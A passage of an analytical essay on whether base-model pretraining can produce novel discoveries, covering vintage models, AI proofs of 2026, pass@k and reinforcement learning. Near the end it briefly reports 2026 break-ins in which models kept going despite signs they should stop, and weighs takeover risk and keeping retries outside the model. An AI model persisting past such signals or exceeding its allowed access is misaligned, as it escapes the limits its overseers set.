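Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that much of the failure came from the way Vafa and colleagues had set up the task. Dividing space into 7,000 tokens removes the information about which positions are close together, so the network has to learn this from examples. They found that the original network had recovered only a blurred map of space, too poor for calculating distances. They trained new networks on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding some noise so that the networks learned to cope with their own errors.

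These networks predicted orbits well, but they did it by Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse. Given 100 earlier positions, a network represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. It represented the force almost perfectly only when Liu and colleagues limited it to two positions.

Two positions are enough because Newton's law works from one moment to the next. If the positions are a short time Δt apart, then approximately

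next position = 2 × current position − previous position − (Δt)² × G M / r², directed away from the sun

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to them, so it has to calculate the pull.

The reply shows that a transformer can learn something equivalent to Newton's law, but it is weaker evidence that transformers can make discoveries. Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they found the force inside it because they knew to look for one. They also used the same value of GM for every orbit, whereas the sun's mass varied in the original data and cannot be determined from two positions.

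More importantly, the networks that fitted ellipses predicted better, because an ellipse drawn through 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Training on prediction error alone therefore favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's law, at least on data that contained only orbits. Newton's law is better because it also covers tides, comets and falling apples, and a network that had to predict all of these would be more likely to learn it. A base model's training text is that varied. But a very large network also has room for a separate rule for each phenomenon, and nobody knows at what point a single law becomes easier to learn.

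In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) see the same preference in AI physics as a whole. Human physics went from predicting patterns to laws like Kepler's and then to general theories. The best-known AI work has gone the other way, from programs that searched for equations to systems such as AlphaFold and the weather forecaster GraphCast, which predict very accurately without providing a clear theory. This partly reflects what people chose to build, since accurate forecasts are useful even when no one understands them.

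### What models this small can show

GPT-6 Astra used nearly 50,000 times as much training compute as talkie, and a run of 10^29 FLOP would use about five million times as much as talkie. On a test of everyday common sense, talkie scored 49.8% and the largest version of GPT-2 scored 48.8%. Predicting from talkie what a very large base model could discover is therefore a bit like predicting GPT-4's abilities from GPT-2's. Both Yudkowsky and Gwern would expect vintage models of today's size to fail as they do, so these failures don't favour either view.

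A success would be much more informative. If even a small model, checked carefully for leaks, reached a result that scientists found decades after its training text was written, it would refute the claim that predicting existing text can't lead to new knowledge. The decoded cipher is a very weak example of such a success. The gradual improvement at Python is slightly better evidence for optimism about scale, but it doesn't justify extrapolating far. A model that gets better at one-line programs won't necessarily learn to write long ones, and Python problems with examples in the prompt test how well a model learns a notation, which is very different from inventing a theory.

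Vintage models also can't be scaled up much. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion tokens would support a model with 50 billion parameters, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as GPT-3. Going over the text four times would raise this to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a two-hundredth of Astra's compute. Other languages and better scans would help, but there is far less text from before 1931 than the 300 trillion tokens of public text that exist now. If deriving general relativity takes a base model trained with 10^29 FLOP, no model trained only on the text available in 1911 will ever do it.

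A later cutoff would allow larger models. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, which economists use to test financial forecasts without hindsight, though the largest has only 4 billion parameters. Developers could test whether a much larger model with a 2011 cutoff can find the gene-editing method that biologists published in 2012. The model could learn from the modern web, but later information would be harder to keep out of its training data, because people edit web pages long after the date at the top.

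## What AI discoveries since 2025 show about pretraining

Vintage models are too small to have discovered anything that people did not already know. Much larger systems trained on modern text have made hundreds of discoveries, most clearly in mathematics. These systems have also had a great deal of post-training, so separating its effects from those of pretraining requires experiments on smaller models.

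### From none to hundreds

In early 2025 the AI researcher Cole Wyeth wrote that language models had memorised more than any person could, but had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any science. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, asked for counterexamples and began with a rumour that a chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis had asked a model for help. The model reportedly explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change to the setup, which worked. The chemist then searched for the idea online and could not find it.

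Readers offered a few more cases, but Wyeth was not convinced. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program, had found a new mathematical object, but the language model was only one part of the program. The mathematicians Ghrist, Gould and Lopez credited models with an interesting conjecture and an elegant proof, but the mathematicians had already proved the conjecture themselves. Wyeth later added that models may suggest many ideas, and that people hear only about the ones that work. Wyeth said that a proof of any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose.

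RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (June 2025) also found no new scientific concept from a language model. It made two good predictions: that people would dispute the words "novel" and "useful" for years, and that the first discoveries might come in pure mathematics, because a computer can verify a proof.

Progress was modest at first. By early 2026 AI had helped with about 100 of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math*. It had mostly found the answers in old papers, but at least two of the proofs were original. In May OpenAI published a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August the company announced solutions to ten more open problems. Zvi reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major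 Open Mathematics Problems* that the tokens needed to find them would have cost customers about $2,000 in total.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 answers Wyeth's worry about selection, because the number of attempts is known. An unreleased model worked on about 4,000 open problems, and the company published 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved. For 42%, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress.

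On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The ranking is based on how many papers mention a problem, so it measures fame more than depth. People also worked closely with the models on some of the solutions.

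Discovery has sped up more in some fields than in others. METR compared public records in August 2026 and found that reports of security holes had risen sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Progress in mathematics had probably accelerated too, but METR saw no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms faster.

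There has since been progress on one of those seven. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n to some power, and between 1990 and 2024 mathematicians lowered the best known power by only 0.004, to 2.371. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a bound of 9/4, or 2.25, among OpenAI's October results. Results in mathematics and security are easy to check, which helps to explain why progress came first in those fields. It can't be the whole explanation, because timing a faster algorithm is easy too.

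### What was new in three proofs

A set of whole numbers, such as 6, 10 and 15, is primitive if no member divides another. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if a primitive set contains only large numbers, the sum of 1/(a ln a) over its members a cannot be much more than 1. GPT-5.4 Pro proved the conjecture in 2026 without human help. Jared Lichtman, who had proved a related conjecture as a doctoral student, had been working on this one for years.

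Since 1935, people working on these sums had started by translating them into probability. The model kept to the original analysis and used the von Mangoldt function Λ, which equals ln p at every power of a prime p and 0 everywhere else. Adding up Λ over the divisors of n gives ln n. For 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute ln 2 + ln 3 + ln 2 = ln 12. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because it went against their taste.

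Lichtman, Terence Tao and others turned the idea into a general method based on random walks. In one version the walk goes downward, a direction that people suggested. It starts at n and divides by q with probability Λ(q)/ln n. From 12 it goes to 6 with probability 0.28, to 4 with probability 0.44 and to 3 with probability 0.28. Each number in the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit a primitive set at most once, which limits how large the set's sum can be. The method also settled a second conjecture from 1966 and gave a short proof of the conjecture that Lichtman had already proved.

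Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles with many variables. Each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured that when the rules can't all hold, it is NP-hard even to distinguish a puzzle in which nearly all of them can from one in which hardly any can. The conjecture implies that, for many practical optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is also NP-hard.

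Proofs of this kind often encode each value as a very long string of bits, so that a checker who reads only a few of them can detect most cheating. The long code, a standard encoding, uses 2^20 bits, or about a million, for one of 20 possible values. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture with a code of its own, and a Lean certificate confirms the proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, who had tried for many years to prove the conjecture. Moshkovitz called the code completely new and "some alien craziness", built by a strange recursive construction. She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and thought there might be another proof with a more natural code.

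The third example concerns prime numbers. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how far the number of primes below x can be from the standard estimate. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros from any fixed-width strip of the region where they might lie. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, and this result puts the estimate within about 10^21 of the true number. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since reduced that margin to a few trillion.

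The 199-page proof of the 7/8 result introduces a new sieve (a technique for counting primes), but it mainly makes two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one verdict on its originality: "nothing much". They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

### The dispute over novelty

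Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2026 that AI's mathematical results so far were all "conceptually stale". Ruthenis meant counterexamples and other constructions, including one that settled the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. These were laborious and hard to get right, but Ruthenis thought the models had built them from known parts by known methods. Ruthenis also thought it significant that models had settled such a famous problem before producing even a small new concept.

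This describes the results known before October better than those published since. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. But a general proof can rely on old ingredients as much as a counterexample can. The 7/8 result covers every zero of the zeta function, and its ingredients were mostly old.

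Moshkovitz's judgement is better evidence of new concepts, although it is one expert's reaction on the night the paper came out. In the discussion of Ruthenis's argument, another writer suggested judging results by how long experts take to absorb them. The writer said that even experts need a long time to absorb great work by the best mathematicians, but that they had understood the AI results almost at once. The Unique Games proof does well on this test, since almost nobody understood it when it appeared. But that was partly because it was badly written, and a proof can be hard to read without being deep.

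An idea is more telling if other people can use it on new problems. The random walks for primitive sets pass this test, and Tao thought they revealed a closer link between two areas of mathematics than anyone had made explicit. The unit distance counterexample also passes, because within a week people had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Both results came before October, so Ruthenis was probably too harsh even about the earlier work.

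Much human mathematics also reuses old ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from a different field. OpenAI's model had used this trick, and two papers that relied on it, to solve two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as could be. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". Knowing the whole literature makes such connections easier to notice, and a model learns that literature in pretraining.

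Mathematicians also value definitions and theories, which are harder to count. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis writes that the real innovation in one of his unpublished papers was two definitions, which other people later used in a 700-page book. First Proof tests AI on problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. Its organisers mark only proofs, and they don't yet know how to measure whether a system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. None of the famous results of 2026 is a new theory on the scale of Einstein's, and these successes are poor evidence about whether models could produce one.

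All three proofs still count as novel results. Wyeth's 2025 claim no longer holds, and any version of the convex-hull argument meant to cover post-trained models is wrong.

### How many attempts a base model needs

The simplest way to look for hidden ability in a base model is to let it try many times. If it has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

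1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01 and k = 256, this is 92%. A model that looks hopeless at a problem after one attempt may therefore solve it almost every time if a checker can pick out the correct answer. Pass@k is the average of this figure over a set of problems. The invented example below shows how reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256:

| Problem | Base model, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | After reinforcement learning, 1 attempt | After reinforcement learning, 256 attempts |
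|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Medium | 5% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Hard | 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12% | 97% | 43% | 67% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics with checkable answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. In another run, reinforcement learning raised the one-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

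Some of the base models' correct answers could have been lucky guesses. In the AIME, an American school competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on five of the six AIME problems they could judge, and on 24 of 25 problems from an easier test. The result also held for programming problems, where guessing is very unlikely to work because a program has to pass many tests. However, the starting models there had already had some post-training.

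The team also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were under the base model. They were about as predictable as the base model's own most typical answers, which the team took as evidence that the trained model was using reasoning the base model already had. But this check covered only two problems, and averages can hide the tokens that matter. Suppose an answer has 2,000 tokens, and the base model gives three decisive ones a probability of 1% each. Those three raise the average loss by only 0.007, but the base model would produce all three just once in a million attempts.

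Aayush Karan and Yilun Du came to a similar conclusion in 2025 by changing how they sampled from a base model. They sampled whole answers with a probability proportional to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the answer and α is greater than 1. If the correct answer has a probability of 2% and 980 wrong answers have 0.1% each, setting α = 4 raises the correct answer's probability to more than 99%. No computer can list every possible answer, so their software repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and keeps or rejects the change based on the probabilities of the two versions.

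Without further training or a checker, this method brought base models close to reinforcement-trained ones on mathematics and science questions, and sometimes ahead of them in programming. Like a low temperature, it fails when the wrong answers are concentrated on one answer. If the base model also gave a single wrong answer a probability of 3%, the correct one would end up with only about 16%. The method's success therefore suggests that the correct answer was often already among the base model's most likely answers on these tests.

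In the s1 work, a thousand written-out examples were enough to bring out long reasoning. This also suggests that pretraining supplied most of the skill that small models need for school and university problems. That skill may not have come from human writing alone, since the training text of recent base models can include worked solutions by models trained with reinforcement learning.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

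Reinforcement learning has trouble teaching a model to solve problems that it never solves by chance. A common method, called GRPO, has the model answer a problem several times and gives each answer a score:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is set to zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem one time in a thousand, all eight answers will be wrong more than 99% of the time.

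Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this obstacle. They gave each model up to 256 attempts at each problem, then picked ten problems it rarely solved and ten it never solved. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems, then used reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, the share of test problems that the models solved within 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

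The new solutions first came from the teacher, so this is better evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a new skill than that it can find one. At least three of the five starting models had also been post-trained before this. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts they allowed. Their finding doesn't show how the stronger model got its skill. Cai and colleagues cite other work in which longer and more carefully controlled reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve.

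Reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before, without a teacher, if easy problems prepare it for harder ones. Suppose that a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. It then solves the problem in about one attempt in a million, so 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. But it solves three-step problems one time in eight, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to work. If training on those raises its success on single steps to 90%, it will solve the 20-step problem 12% of the time. A tester would then see the model solve a problem that had seemed impossible for it, even though it had not learned any new kind of step.

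The gap is much larger for research. If a model gets each step of a 200-step proof right 80% of the time, it would need about 10^19 attempts for an even chance of completing the proof. At 99% per step, it would succeed about once in every seven or eight attempts. A base model gives every possible text some probability, so the one underneath OpenAI's system could in principle have produced the Unique Games proof. But it could also have produced every false proof of the same length, and for a long proof, almost certainly no one could run enough attempts to find the right one.

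Recognising dead ends also helps a model get through a long proof. In October 2025, Toby Ord attributed most of the gain in the first reasoning models to their ability to use longer reasoning well, about 30 times longer in one example. Published proofs rarely include failed attempts, so they give base models few examples of how to recognise a dead end. Reinforcement learning also rewards a correct answer whether or not people would have written it, which removes the obstacle Millidge described for pure predictors.

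Ord also noted that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of compute. An attempt of 10,000 tokens may provide only one bit of information: whether the final answer was right. So the models' knowledge of mathematics probably came from pretraining. Reinforcement learning could still have taught them new skills, though. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person from the results of games against itself, without seeing any human games.

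Yue and colleagues tested small models trained with fairly little reinforcement learning, and left open whether much more of it would give a model abilities that its base model lacks. AI companies have since used far more. Most likely, pretraining gave the systems of 2026 the facts and most of the individual reasoning steps, and reinforcement learning made them reliable enough to combine hundreds of those steps. It is unknown whether reinforcement learning also taught them steps that their base models lacked. The strange code in the Unique Games proof would be a good test case, since a developer could give the base model the start of the construction and measure how likely it is to find the next step.

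### Whether discovery needs an agent

People chose nearly all the problems that AI solved in 2026, but often did little else. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes the routine with some irony as finding an open problem that a respected mathematician has written down, pasting it into a chatbot, adding some encouragement and waiting an hour or two. OpenAI similarly says that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the 372 results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The 7/8 result did not come from the standard procedure.

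A short prompt leaves most of the decisions to the model. For an earlier project on the Riemann hypothesis, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at it, and the model made the mathematical choices from then on. A model that works on a proof for hours has to pick smaller claims to prove, notice when one fails, and try another. It writes each step partly to make later steps possible. This is goal-directed work, even though it is done in text and need not affect the outside world.

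Ordinary software can also do the choosing, testing and retrying, as it did in FunSearch. One of FunSearch's problems was to find a large cap set, a collection of points on a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, with three positions along each, the grid has 6,561 points. The language model wrote millions of short programs for building such sets. Other software ran the programs, measured the sets and gave the best programs back to the model as a starting point for more. A few of the programs produced a set of 512 points, larger than any that mathematicians had found.

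Software that selects the best attempts can make up for a very unreliable model. Suppose a discovery needs ten improvements in a row, and the model finds the next one once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of getting all ten in a single attempt is 10^−30. But if software keeps each improvement as soon as it appears, the search needs only about 10,000 attempts. The scoring program, which people wrote and can read, contains the goal of finding a large set. The model only has to write plausible programs, and it doesn't need a memory of earlier attempts or a goal of its own.

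Wyeth objected that the larger system made the discovery, which is fair as a matter of credit. But it also means that a language model can contribute to a discovery without being an agent. FunSearch came out before companies began using heavy reinforcement learning to train models to reason, so it is closer to the case of a pure predictor than any of the 2026 results, although its model had been fine-tuned. A base model could do the same job if programmers formatted its prompts carefully, because unusable outputs do little harm when software discards them.

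This kind of search works best when partial success gets a partial score. For example, a set of 500 points scores higher than one of 400, but half a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture gets no score. Lean can confirm an intermediate claim, but not whether it will be useful. To judge that, a scaffold could use a base model to predict which of several claims an expert would try next. Karan and Du's results suggest that base models have better judgement than their ordinary samples reveal, but no one has shown that this is enough for a long proof.

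These results count only slightly against the strong form of Yudkowsky's view, that anything able to do deep science would be dangerous. Proving a theorem doesn't require a model of the people who will read it. Systems that have produced hundreds of proofs show that superhuman work in one field is possible without an attempt to take over the world, but Yudkowsky had suspected that mathematics was shallower than science. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to keep going until a proof works may also have contributed to the break-ins of 2026, in which models continued despite signs that they should stop. If the danger comes from the model's own persistence, there is a case for having software outside the model handle retries, so that people can limit them.

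Experimental science makes this separation harder to keep. The chemist in Demski's story supplied the problem, carried out the suggested change and saw that it worked, so the model only needed to predict a good answer. People can keep this role as long as they can test most of what a model suggests. When each test takes a month and the model makes a thousand suggestions, something has to decide which few to try and what to do after they fail. A system that made those decisions well for years would be an agent, whether they came from the network or the software around it.
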